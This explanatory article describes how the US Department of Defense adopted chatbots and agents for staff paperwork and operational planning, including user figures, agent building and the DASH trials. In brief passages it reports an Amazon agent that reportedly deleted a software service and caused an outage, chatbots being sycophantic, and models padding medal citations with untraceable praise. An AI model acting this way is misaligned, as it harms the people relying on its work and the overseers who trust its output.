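# Generative AI chatbots in US military planning, and the public-relations risks of showing them in use

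## How the US military adopted chatbots

Since December 2025, nearly everyone who works for the US Department of Defense has been able to use a commercial AI chatbot on an office computer. Staff use it mainly for paperwork, and the military reportedly used other AI tools heavily in the 2026 war with Iran. The department's leaders proudly publicize its use of AI in photographs, posts, speeches and press releases. Some of that publicity has embarrassed them. In July 2026, for instance, an official picture showed a prompt that seemed to ask an AI agent to "create a war".

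The Department of Defense is also called the "Department of War". An executive order of 5 September 2025 introduced the newer name as a secondary designation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), and a formal change would take an act of Congress. "Department of Defense" is still the legal name, but official press releases now mostly use "Department of War". "The Pentagon" refers to the same organisation.

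### What a chatbot is, and why it can be wrong

A large language model is an AI system that produces text by predicting what should come next. Its developers split an enormous amount of text into tokens (words or parts of words) and adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts each token well from the ones before it. When someone uses the model, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it: P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own attempts, so that it follows instructions instead of merely continuing a text.

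The model generates likely continuations of text without checking whether they are true. If an officer asks what time a battalion leaves for an exercise, and the model has never had access to the timetable, it may answer "0600" because military orders contain many early-morning departure times. It may give that answer in the same tone it would use for a time copied from the real order. Engineers call an invented answer like this a hallucination. Newer models hallucinate less and more often reply that they lack the information, but a reader still can't tell a true answer from a false one by how well it reads.

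A partial remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages in a collection of files and adds them to the request. When the Department of War launched its chatbot portal, it said in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) that this technique, together with a link to Google Search, "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", but it gave no error rate. The search may still turn up a regulation that has since changed, or the model may misread the current one.

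A chatbot is a program that lets a person type requests, called prompts, to a model and read its replies. An agent is a chatbot set up with standing instructions, sources and tools so that it can carry out a task in several steps. For example, an office might use an agent to open a folder of weekly reports, sort the entries under headings and draft a summary for the chief to correct.

### Staff work and the networks it runs on

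The commander of a large unit has a staff of officers, enlisted specialists and civilians, divided into sections that handle personnel, intelligence, operations, supply, communications and other functions. When a higher headquarters assigns a mission, the staff works out what the mission requires and gathers information about the enemy, the terrain and its own forces. It then develops and compares several courses of action, or possible ways of carrying out the mission. The commander chooses one, and the staff writes the order. At other times, the staff writes readiness reports, memos, briefing slides, performance evaluations and contract papers.

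Nearly all of this ends up as text, much of it in fixed formats, so a machine that drafts text has obvious appeal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, cites a person familiar with uses at OpenAI who described the vast majority of military work as unclassified, routine and heavy on documents. OpenAI has an interest in this estimate because it sells to the department, but officials describe the everyday uses in much the same way.

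Which chatbot a staff officer may use depends on how secret the material is. The department runs unclassified work on a network called NIPRNet, secret work on SIPRNet and top-secret work on JWICS. It has other closed systems for special access programmes, which limit information to approved individuals. An officer may not copy a plan from SIPRNet into a chatbot on NIPRNet. Sky Moore, then chief technology officer of Central Command, the headquarters for US forces in the Middle East, described the effect of this separation at an industry conference in October 2024. According to AFCEA's *U.S. Central Command Employs Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence*, a person on the secret network who wanted to look something up had to turn to another screen, remember the answer and type it back in.

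The separation also makes chatbots for secret work slow and costly to provide. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that secret and top-secret work needs an "air-gapped" cloud that has no connection to other systems and that only the department can use (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026).

The department grades cloud systems by Impact Level, according to the data they may hold. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive government information that isn't classified but still requires specific safeguards (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*). Levels 6 and 7 are for classified networks. GenAI.mil, the portal that gives department staff their commercial chatbots, is accredited at Level 5, so staff may enter a personnel roster or a draft contract,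 but nothing classified. A photograph of a GenAI.mil screen could therefore reveal text that nobody may publish.

### The in-house tools

Before GenAI.mil, the armed services had their own chatbots, including the Army's CamoGPT and the Air Force's NIPRGPT. The Air Force showed NIPRGPT to reporters in June 2024. Its research laboratory had built the tool for the unclassified network, at Impact Level 4, as a "sandbox" where staff could experiment and the service could watch what they did. AFCEA quotes Collen Roller, one of the scientists behind the tool, as saying that one reason for having it was that people had been putting documents into the public version of ChatGPT, where OpenAI could collect them.

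Central Command adapted NIPRGPT for the secret network and called the result CENTGPT. Moore's account of it is more useful than most official statements because it includes a failure. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the command's workload jumped within a day, and staff asked whether a model could summarise meetings and put the summaries into the different templates that the Joint Staff, the National Security Council and others wanted. The attempt went badly because the presenters changed from meeting to meeting, and Moore's office could not find one fixed prompt that produced good summaries every time.

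CENTGPT worked better for three other uses. Programmers liked it for writing code, where, as Moore noted, a mistake shows up quickly because the program doesn't work as it should. Disclosure officers used it for a first sort of documents that the command might release to the public or to allies. People also used it for office tasks such as summarising long papers. CENTGPT had a little over 500 users by then, with close to 50 online at busy times. Each had to sign a statement accepting responsibility for whatever they presented, regardless of what the model had given them.

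By 2024, the department already had working chatbots on both a secret network and an unclassified one. It lacked a single tool for everybody, and its own tools used different models from the ones people had at home.

### GenAI.mil and the January 2026 strategy

In the summer of 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. In August it moved its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office under Michael to speed up adoption. On 9 December it opened GenAI.mil to service members, civilians and contractors, with one model, Google's Gemini for Government. The announcement was so abrupt that some staff wondered whether their computers had been hacked. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the whole workforce to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War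 Department's AI System Options*).

Within two months, by early February 2026, the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force had all made GenAI.mil their preferred platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Navy made it mandatory, and the Air Force began to retire NIPRGPT. The Army kept some access to its older models. The exception was the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and was developing its own chatbot, Ask Hamilton, though its personnel could reportedly access GenAI.mil too.

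By then the portal was part of a formal strategy. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) dates three memoranda to 9 January 2026 and a speech by Hegseth to 12 January. The strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and rests on seven "Pace-Setting Projects". The Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* lists GenAI.mil among them, with swarms, software agents for managing battles, and faster use of intelligence in weapons. The strategy puts an office chatbot and battle-management agents, which are very different tools, under one heading and one timetable.

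Hegseth's speech, given at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas, was mostly about speed. According to Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the AI office had 30 days to define "deployment velocity metrics" for the seven projects and would report on them at least monthly. A new team could waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth said barriers in testing and evaluation, data sharing, security approvals and contracting now counted as "operational risks". He also redefined "responsible AI" as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and within the law. Lopez does not report him announcing any measure of whether the AI's answers were truthful.

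### New models, classified networks and a new name

Anthropic's model, Claude, was supposed to join GenAI.mil but never did. The company wanted contract terms barring the use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being allowed any use its leaders considered lawful. Early in 2026, it designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal judge found the department's actions "illegal and baseless", according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

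Other companies accepted the department's terms. On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks, at Impact Levels 6 and 7, "for lawful operational use". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight firms: SpaceX (which had merged with xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some reports list seven because Oracle joined later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The agreements did not mean the tools were already working, and in late September James Mazol, a deputy to Michael, still spoke of the models' spread to the secret and top-secret networks in the future tense.

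On the unclassified side, GenAI.mil was becoming a place for staff to look things up as well as write. In June the Department of War moved GAMECHANGER, a search tool covering more than 50,000 defence policy documents, into it. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government followed on 31 August, both late. Hegseth had promised Grok for January, and Kelley and Konkel (2026) had reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* that ChatGPT was due in early July. The department described ChatGPT Mil as a tool for "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning, policy, logistics and administration.

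The last change was to terminology. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one. The department's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, according to the official announcement cited in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems well beyond human ability, so an outsider could easily misread the department's newer releases, which concern the same chatbots as before.

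The office's website shrank at about the same time. Its leadership page listed only two officials (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI software for command and intelligence.

### How many people use it

Officials have given a new user figure almost every month, and the figures count different things. The usual starting point is 80,000, which Michael described as the number of "AI users" in December 2025. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes Mazol using the same number for the start of Trump's second term, eleven months earlier, and saying that those people were using "homebrew" models. In both accounts, the 80,000 were using tools that predated GenAI.mil, so a growth rate that starts from them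 compares two different products.

Most of the later figures are running totals of everyone who has ever used the portal, so they can only rise, and someone who tried GenAI.mil once in December and never returned is still counted. In May 2026, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts. That is about 44 prompts per user over five and a half months, or roughly two a week. Some people must have used it far more than that, so many others can hardly have used it at all. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put the total at close to 1.7 million at the start of July. Growth then nearly stopped. At the end of August, the department said it had "onboarded" more than 1.7 million users, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

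Official statements disagree about daily use. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", and Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported this as 1.5 million daily users, up from 80,000 at launch. In September Mazol put the number who use it "pretty much every day" at about half a million. Michael was probably quoting the running total of people who had ever tried the portal, since 1.5 million falls between the totals for May and late June. A two-thirds drop in daily use over the summer is much less likely. Half a million daily users is still about three in ten of those who had ever tried the portal, and one in six of the department's three million staff.

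*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes the highest figure to a senior official. That figure appeared within two days of Mazol's statement that 1.7 million people had used the portal since it opened. The two conflict, because a portal cannot have more users in one week than in its whole history. Mazol's total may have been out of date, since it had barely changed since July, or the weekly figure may count something like sessions or accounts. Until the department publishes a definition, half a million regular users is the safer number to quote.

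| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January or December 2025 | about 80,000 | users of generative AI before GenAI.mil | Harper; DefenseScoop |
| February 2026 | 1.1 million | unique users to date | DefenseScoop |
| May 2026 | 1.3 million | users, period not stated | CDO Magazine |
| 12 June 2026 | 1.5 million | people using AI "every day", probably a running total | DefenseScoop |
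| 31 August 2026 | over 1.7 million | unique users "onboarded" since launch | MeriTalk |
| 22 September 2026 | about 500,000 | near-daily "power users" | Harper |
| late September 2026 | over 2 million | users in one week, basis unclear | Graham |

None of these numbers shows that the chatbots work well. Staff use them partly because their superiors tell them to. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said in April that employees were "pressurized to use it". He also doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for the time saved, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with PCs. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reports both remarks.

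Other armed forces have also built chatbots, but the best-known ones are much smaller than the US military's portal, which is open to three million people. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama, a model that Meta offers for download, into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. In March 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was training a ChatGPT-like model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. Both reports described specialist tools that were still in development.

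## Using a chatbot for reports and other staff paperwork

Much of the military's everyday chatbot use involves turning notes into documents for superiors. A typical example is the weekly report. Each part of an office sends in a few lines about what it did, and one person merges them, cuts what the chief doesn't need and puts the rest under fixed headings. Some offices call this a Weekly Action Report, or WAR, and the July 2026 photograph apparently showed an agent for writing one.

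A user can paste the notes into a chatbot every Friday and retype the request. Since 10 March 2026 staff have also been able to save the request as an agent with Agent Designer, a GenAI.mil tool that runs on Google's Gemini. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, this takes "absolutely no coding experience", and staff can use the tool for after-action reports, memos based on controlled unclassified images, and apps that analyse financial data. Kelly's *Gemini for Government* (2026), written for Google, adds award submissions and background papers for meetings. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon says employees can create their own ‘custom AI assistants’* (2026) noted that the tool came with some ready-made agents.

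### Building an agent for the weekly report

Google Cloud publishes instructions for the commercial version of the tool, now called Workflow Builder. The version on GenAI.mil has had fewer features, but the steps follow much the same order.

The user starts by typing a description of what the agent should do. Google Cloud advises against one-line requests and recommends stating the sources, the length, the tone and anything to leave out. For a weekly report, a usable description might be:

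> Draft the supply section's weekly report from the notes I attach. Write each entry as one sentence under one of the template's headings, and include its date and the name of the note it came from. Use only facts in the notes. Write "nothing to report" under an empty heading. If two notes conflict, show me both and ask which is right.

Before describing the report to the chatbot, the user has to decide what it is for. A complete record of the week needs different instructions from a short list of things the chief must act on. If the description is vague, the draft usually reads smoothly but could have come from any office.

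Because the notes change weekly while the template and list of abbreviations stay the same, it is safer to store only the template and list in the agent's "Knowledge" section and attach each week's notes to the chat. In the commercial version, the software feeds every file in that section to the model again at each turn, up to a combined 800,000 tokens, so old notes left there will get mixed in with new ones. A repair that the office finished in May could then appear as news in June. The user can also switch off sources the report doesn't need, such as public websites.

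Silas Schaeffer, a contractor at the Joint Personnel Recovery Agency, built an agent on GenAI.mil that writes a morning brief on personnel recovery news, and described the experience in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*. At the time, agents could use public sources and uploaded files, but could not reach e-mail or SharePoint, where offices keep their shared documents. A scheduled agent could therefore write the news brief unattended, but for a weekly report somebody had to gather the notes by hand.

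The user must also decide what data to enter, and a mistake here won't show in the draft, however good it looks. Nothing classified may go into GenAI.mil. The portal's version of ChatGPT keeps data within its own environment and does not use it for training, according to Fortune (2026). Even so, a report on vehicle repairs doesn't need the name of the mechanic who was off sick. Notes that are harmless separately can also reveal something sensitive together, such as which unit is short of vehicles and until when. Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, points out in Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) that members of the public can request correspondence from government platforms, so users should type nothing they would hate to see in a newspaper.

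The user then chooses the format. Plain headings with one-sentence entries are a good choice because they are easy to compare with the notes and the software handles them well. Schaeffer found that GenAI.mil often mishandled tables and fonts and couldn't produce a spreadsheet file, so users copied the text out and built their own. Padding is harder to notice than formatting errors. For example, the chatbot may change "inspected 12 trucks" to "successfully inspected 12 trucks, ensuring readiness", even though nobody recorded whether the trucks passed.

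A preview pane lets the user test the agent before releasing it. The best test material is the notes from a past week for which the office already has a good report, preferably a week with a cancelled event and two similar jobs. Typical errors are reporting a planned visit as if it had happened, merging two repairs into one, or attaching a figure to the wrong unit. A missing entry is harder to catch because the draft shows no sign of it, so the user has to compare the number of entries in the notes and the draft.

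If an error is unlikely to recur, the user can simply edit the draft. Corrections that will be needed again belong in the agent's standing instructions, because GenAI.mil kept no memory between chats when Schaeffer used it. After each change to the instructions, the user should test the agent again on the same past week's material, since an instruction to be brief, for example, may make it leave out the dates.

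Last, the user shares the agent. Google Cloud's *Workflow Builder overview* describes sharing with chosen users or groups, but Schaeffer had to add colleagues one at a time. He had no link to send them, so they had to know where in the menu to look. The agent also couldn't e-mail the finished brief to anyone, even its builder. Schaeffer called it "not yet the autonomous staff officer many were hoping for".

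Someone also has to maintain a shared agent. AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, an article sponsored by Google, notes in discussing what happens to personal AI assistants that military personnel often change jobs every two or three years. A successor will quickly spot an outdated template but could easily miss an old instruction to leave out a topic that has since become important.

### How much staff use their agents

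Staff adopted the tool quickly. They built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks and used them in more than 1.1 million sessions, according to an unnamed official cited in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). A session is one person using one agent once. DefenseScoop reported that Glassman, the research official, had earlier spoken of 100,000 agents in two weeks. The longer period fits the launch date, and Glassman may have been counting from the day the AI office began releasing its own agents.

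Session counts measure use better than the number of agents does. Each agent averaged about eleven sessions. The total implies an average of at least 220,000 sessions a week since the launch, but the official put the current rate at about 180,000, so use had probably peaked early, while people were trying the tool out. At 180,000 sessions a week, the average agent ran less than twice a week. Because a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions, many of the others must have gone unused.

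Some of the most popular agents drafted after-action reports and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. The official stressed that a person would review these drafts, and cited the tool's authorisation at Impact Level 5 as a safeguard. That authorisation covers how information is handled, so an agent can meet every security control and still make factual errors in a report, such as giving the wrong date.

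Sceptics quoted in the same article worried about agents running out of control, and cited one at Amazon that reportedly deleted a software service to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. The agents Schaeffer described are unlikely to do that kind of damage, since they could not send so much as an e-mail. The more likely harm is that an agent writes something incorrect and a person forwards it.

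The services have been training people to use the tools. DefenseScoop reported that in February 2026 the Army was teaching the people who write its doctrine, the manuals on how soldiers should operate, to use approved AI tools "immediately". One lesson showed how to find a historical example with a chatbot, which could embarrass the Army if the chatbot invented a battle. At Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma, a workshop on 23 July drew so many people that latecomers stood along the walls. Highland's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes a demonstration of an agent that answers questions from a single official document, such as the rules on dress and appearance.

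That is a sensible design because the user can look up the answer in the document, but the document has to be kept current. The instructors suggested the Air Force's fitness standards as another suitable source, and the service had just updated those. An agent with the old version would keep giving the old answers until somebody replaced the file.

### Evaluations, medal citations and counselling statements

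Chatbots also draft documents that affect careers. Burke writes that leaders across the armed forces use ChatGPT and similar tools for supervisors' evaluations, which influence promotion; medal citations, which explain why someone earned an award; and counselling statements, which record what a leader told a subordinate about his or her performance. Burke cites only a web search, so the scale of this use is unknown. Official encouragement is easier to document. Highland, an Air Force lieutenant writing for the base, says agents could save hours on tasks including award packages and performance reports.

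This paperwork was also done badly before chatbots. Burke's first end-of-tour award in the Army arrived two years late and was clearly another officer's with the name changed. Burke also cites a 2015 study in which many leaders skipped the quarterly counselling that the Army required and made up the dates. A chatbot draft that the supervisor has read could be an improvement on this.

Burke's objection is about trust. Some soldiers would rather have no feedback than feedback from a machine, even if every word were correct, because a leader who automates it appears to have better things to do. This is persuasive for counselling, where the leader's attention is most of the value, but weaker for medal citations, which follow a formula. The danger with citations is that the model may exaggerate. If a supervisor supplies two thin facts and asks for a full paragraph, it may pad the text with praise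 or even an achievement that nobody can trace. The recipient then has an advantage when competing for promotion with people whose supervisors stuck to the record.

Burke advises using the chatbot late in drafting. Burke estimates that it can turn nothing into a "70% product" within seconds, but finds it most useful for taking a 95% product to 100%, and only when the user knows the subject. The percentages are impressions, but the advice suits personnel papers well. The supervisor writes down the facts and the judgement, and the chatbot tidies the language.

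### What is known about time saved

The department can count agents and sessions from its own records, but it has mostly relied on people's estimates of hours saved. In early spring 2026, the Navy's information office issued a memo encouraging staff to measure the time AI saved them. The Navy's chief technology officer, Justin Fanelli, said in SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Navy* that the idea was to write the savings down and then "extrapolate" them. The memo also announced a contest to recognise the "greatest measurable time savings".

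Figures collected this way will probably be too high. Users have to guess how long the task would have taken without the chatbot, and the contest gives them a reason to guess high. They are also more likely to record a quick success than an afternoon lost to a bad draft.

Shaele Baker, a resource specialist at a Navy weapons centre, said AI let a small team work "as if we were 30% larger". Baker had used it to build software for approving purchases, so the figure reflects a redesigned process and is little evidence of how much AI helps with drafting. Jonathan Hudgins, who works for Google and is a lieutenant colonel in the Air Force Reserve, told AFCEA that paperwork took up two to three hours of the day. A chatbot saves an unknown part of that time.

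None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison. A proper test would assign similar reports to two teams, only one of which had a chatbot, and time all the work, including checking and corrections. Reviewers who didn't know which team had written each report would then count the errors. Evidence from private companies is also a reason for caution. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites analysts who found that AI saved individual workers up to an hour a day but had so far raised companies' productivity little or not at all, because too few people used it.

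### Reports to Congress

The boldest claim about time concerns the reports that Congress requires from the department. Congress writes these requirements into law to learn how programmes are going and how the money was spent. Rogelberg cites figures from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, showing that the number of requirements grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020.

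On 12 June 2026 Michael, the technology chief, spoke at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. Speaking as an employee with an annual report to write, he described loading all the papers into the chatbot and having it "draft me a congressional report" in five hours, a job that would otherwise take "200 hours of staffing time". The transcript in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026) confirms these numbers, which the press later quoted.

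That would be a 97.5% cut. Michael did not name a report, say who had timed the work, or say whether the five hours included checking. The remark came in a list of ways people were using GenAI.mil, and it is best treated as an anecdote with round numbers.

The moderator, Dan Patt, then asked about hallucinations and about staff who stop paying attention. Michael replied that "there's risks in everything" and pointed to written policies and training. About 50,000 people had taken an hour-long course with Google, or about one in thirty of the 1.5 million users he claimed. He also compared the chatbot to a web browser, which the department bars staff from using for certain searches. The comparison addresses misuse by staff, but not the problem of a wrong figure in an honest employee's draft.

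Glassman had told a similar story in April. A short-handed team owed Congress a report, and Glassman told it to use GenAI.mil and do its best. About a week later the team returned with what it called the best report it had written in five years. DefenseScoop noted that Glassman did not identify the report. The team was judging its own work, and Congress's opinion of it is unknown.

An error in one of these reports can do more harm than an error in a weekly summary. The chief of an office knows the office and may notice a wrong date, but a congressional committee often has no other regular account of the programme and may base next year's funding partly on the report. If the chatbot has copied last year's delivery date from an old file, the committee will be relying on an outdated schedule. Officials who spend weeks collecting facts for Congress also tend to find out what has gone wrong and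 can answer when a committee member calls, which they may be unable to do if they have only skimmed a draft.

The case for letting chatbots draft these reports is that a person still signs them. eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers* reported that Hegseth told all staff to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". The instructors at Tinker taught that users remain accountable for what they submit. Senior officials have long signed reports that other people drafted, and human drafters also copy old paragraphs and mistype figures. For a team as short-staffed as Glassman's, the alternative may be a late or hasty report.

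This is a good argument as long as somebody checks the draft. Signing a document makes someone responsible for its errors but doesn't help find them. Before chatbots, the signer could rely on a drafter who had looked up each fact. When a chatbot writes the draft, perhaps nobody has looked up the facts, and somebody has to make time to do it.

Suppose a report makes 100 factual claims. Even if drafting took no time, five hours would give the staff at most three minutes to check each claim. That is enough time to confirm a date in an open file, but not to work out which of two conflicting budget tables is current.

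If preparing the draft takes all five hours and someone then spends ten minutes checking each of the 100 claims, the total is 5 + (100 × 10) / 60, or about 22 hours, still only about a ninth of the original 200. If all 1,400 reports were like this one, the extra checking would take about 23,000 hours, a year's work for about eleven full-time employees in a department of three million. If Michael's numbers are roughly right, the department can easily spare the time.

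## Using a chatbot to plan operations and analyse intelligence

An officer can check a draft report against the notes it is based on. A plan is harder to check because it relies on predictions, such as how long a march will take or how an enemy will respond.

The US Army plans operations using the military decision-making process, which has seven steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, development of courses of action, analysis of each course in a war game, comparison of the courses, approval by the commander, and production of the written order. Under Army doctrine, a headquarters should spend no more than about a third of the available time on these steps and leave the rest to the units that must carry out the order, so staffs are usually short of time.

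### The seven steps, with a relief convoy as an example

Suppose a flood has cut off a town, and a brigade must send 20 trucks of drinking water there from a port. The trucks can leave at 0800 and must arrive by 1300. The coast road is 60 km long and crosses a bridge. The valley road is 90 km long and passes a village where an armed group turned trucks back last week. The mountain road avoids the bridge and the village but is 140 km long and slow. If nothing in the files is classified, the staff may use GenAI.mil.

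The mission arrives as an order from higher headquarters, often with dozens of pages of annexes. A chatbot can summarise the order, list every task and deadline, and draft the short warning order that lets the truck company start preparing. It has no information from outside the files. If the brigade commander has just agreed by phone to lend five trucks to another unit, the summary will still list 20 trucks.

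In mission analysis, the staff identifies its tasks, resources and assumptions. A chatbot is useful for listing assumptions, because people tend to overlook the ones they all share. For the convoy, it might list the assumptions that the bridge is still standing and that the town has somewhere to store the water. Someone has to check both in person, because the chatbot can't.

The staff also studies the available intelligence at this stage. A chatbot can condense thirty reports on the armed group into a page, but four reports of a roadblock may all come from one frightened driver. If the reports don't identify their source, the summary can make the roadblock seem independently confirmed.

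The staff then develops courses of action, here one for each road. At 40 km/h on the coast and valley roads and 30 km/h in the mountains, the convoy would arrive at 0930, 1015 or 1240. A chatbot can produce all three outlines in under a minute and add a recommendation:

> I recommend the coast road. It is the shortest route and gets the water to the town three and a half hours before the deadline. The bridge at kilometre 31 has a 25-tonne limit, and the trucks weigh 18 tonnes.

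Every number is in the files and the arithmetic is right, but the plan would put overweight trucks on the bridge. The 18 tonnes listed in a data sheet is the weight of an empty truck. With 9 tonnes of water on board, each truck weighs 27 tonnes.

A planner would find the mistake by asking what each number measures, or by knowing roughly what a loaded water truck weighs, but not by rereading the paragraph. The planner might then think of a fourth course of action, which is to load each truck with only 6 tonnes of water. Each truck would weigh 24 tonnes and could use the bridge, but moving the 180 tonnes of water would take 30 truckloads instead of 20.

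The fourth step is a war game, in which the staff talks through each course of action move by move while someone plays the enemy. A chatbot can play the armed group and suggest many more reactions than a tired intelligence officer would. However, it will play a generic enemy, because it has no way of telling that this group's leader has relatives in the town and would let the water through.

An article from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that AI agents could reduce groupthink and the habit of telling superiors what they want to hear. However, Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026) reports that experts worry chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with the user. A planner can lessen this problem by asking for the weaknesses of all three routes without revealing which one the commander prefers.

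The staff compares the courses of action by scoring them against criteria such as speed and risk. A chatbot can fill in the scoring table, but weighting the criteria takes judgement, and a small change in the weights can reverse the ranking. The valley road delivers the water almost two and a half hours earlier than the mountain road but risks a confrontation. The commander has to decide how much risk to accept to save that time.

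For the approval step, a chatbot can do little beyond preparing the briefing slides. It is more useful for writing the order, which has a fixed format of five paragraphs covering the situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. The main risk is that parts of the order will contradict each other. If the chatbot drafts an order for the coast road and the commander then picks the mountain road, an annex may still allow fuel for 60 km instead of 140.

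For a combat mission, staff would do most of this work on a classified network, where different rules might apply. On the unclassified side, an anonymous department source quoted in Raw Story's *Explosive leak reveals shocking new use of AI in Trump's Pentagon* described a list of dos and don'ts that came with GenAI.mil. The list prohibited using the tool for decisions on attribution, targeting or threat evaluation "without human validation", so staff could still use it for these decisions once a person had checked the answer.

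### The Air Force's DASH trials

The best-known tests of machine-generated courses of action are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force held three in and around Las Vegas in 2025. Software teams built planning tools for each sprint, and some of the tools apparently used large language models. Because the sprints tested specialised software, the results apply only indirectly to the chatbots on GenAI.mil.

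The first trial took place in April, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. The Air Force said AI had made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes.

In the second, in July, the task was to choose the best available weapon system for a given target. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews do this by hand, then had two weeks to build tools for it. The crews produced three options in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference in speed. The figures come from Major General Robert Claude.

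The general added that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gave the example of software picking an infrared-guided weapon for a target in cloudy weather, when cloud can hide the heat that the weapon homes in on. The error resembles the one with the bridge, because the weapon and the target are each plausible but the combination fails.

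Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more upbeat and said the software was as accurate as the human crews. In one case, changing one algorithm "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

Nobody can use 300 options without a way to discard most of them. The 400-fold figure also excludes the time needed to check the options. If an officer needs two minutes to check each one, checking the machine's ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the crews took to write their own three.

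In the third trial, in September, crews from the US, Canada and Britain had an hour to solve problems ranging from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, they typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable. The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses were viable. The organisers saw no hallucinations.

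Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool first reformatted the spreadsheets and reworked the text so its software could read them. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching an executable plan.

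Two other points weaken the comparison. It sets the best of several tools against the typical crew, and Henley gives no score for the others. Organisers also added weather by hand, as airfield closures or delays, because the simulation couldn't fully include it. The trial therefore did little to show whether developers had fixed the kind of error the general described in the summer.

The trials are good evidence that software can quickly draft options for an unfamiliar problem when someone has prepared the data well. They are weaker evidence about its use as an aid, which is how a staff would really use it. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, made a modest claim about that use, describing some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation.

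### Tests with planning staffs

The ideal test would give the same mission to two similar staffs, only one with a chatbot, and have independent officers judge the plans. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) may describe such a test. It reports that teams with AI agents completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output at least as good.

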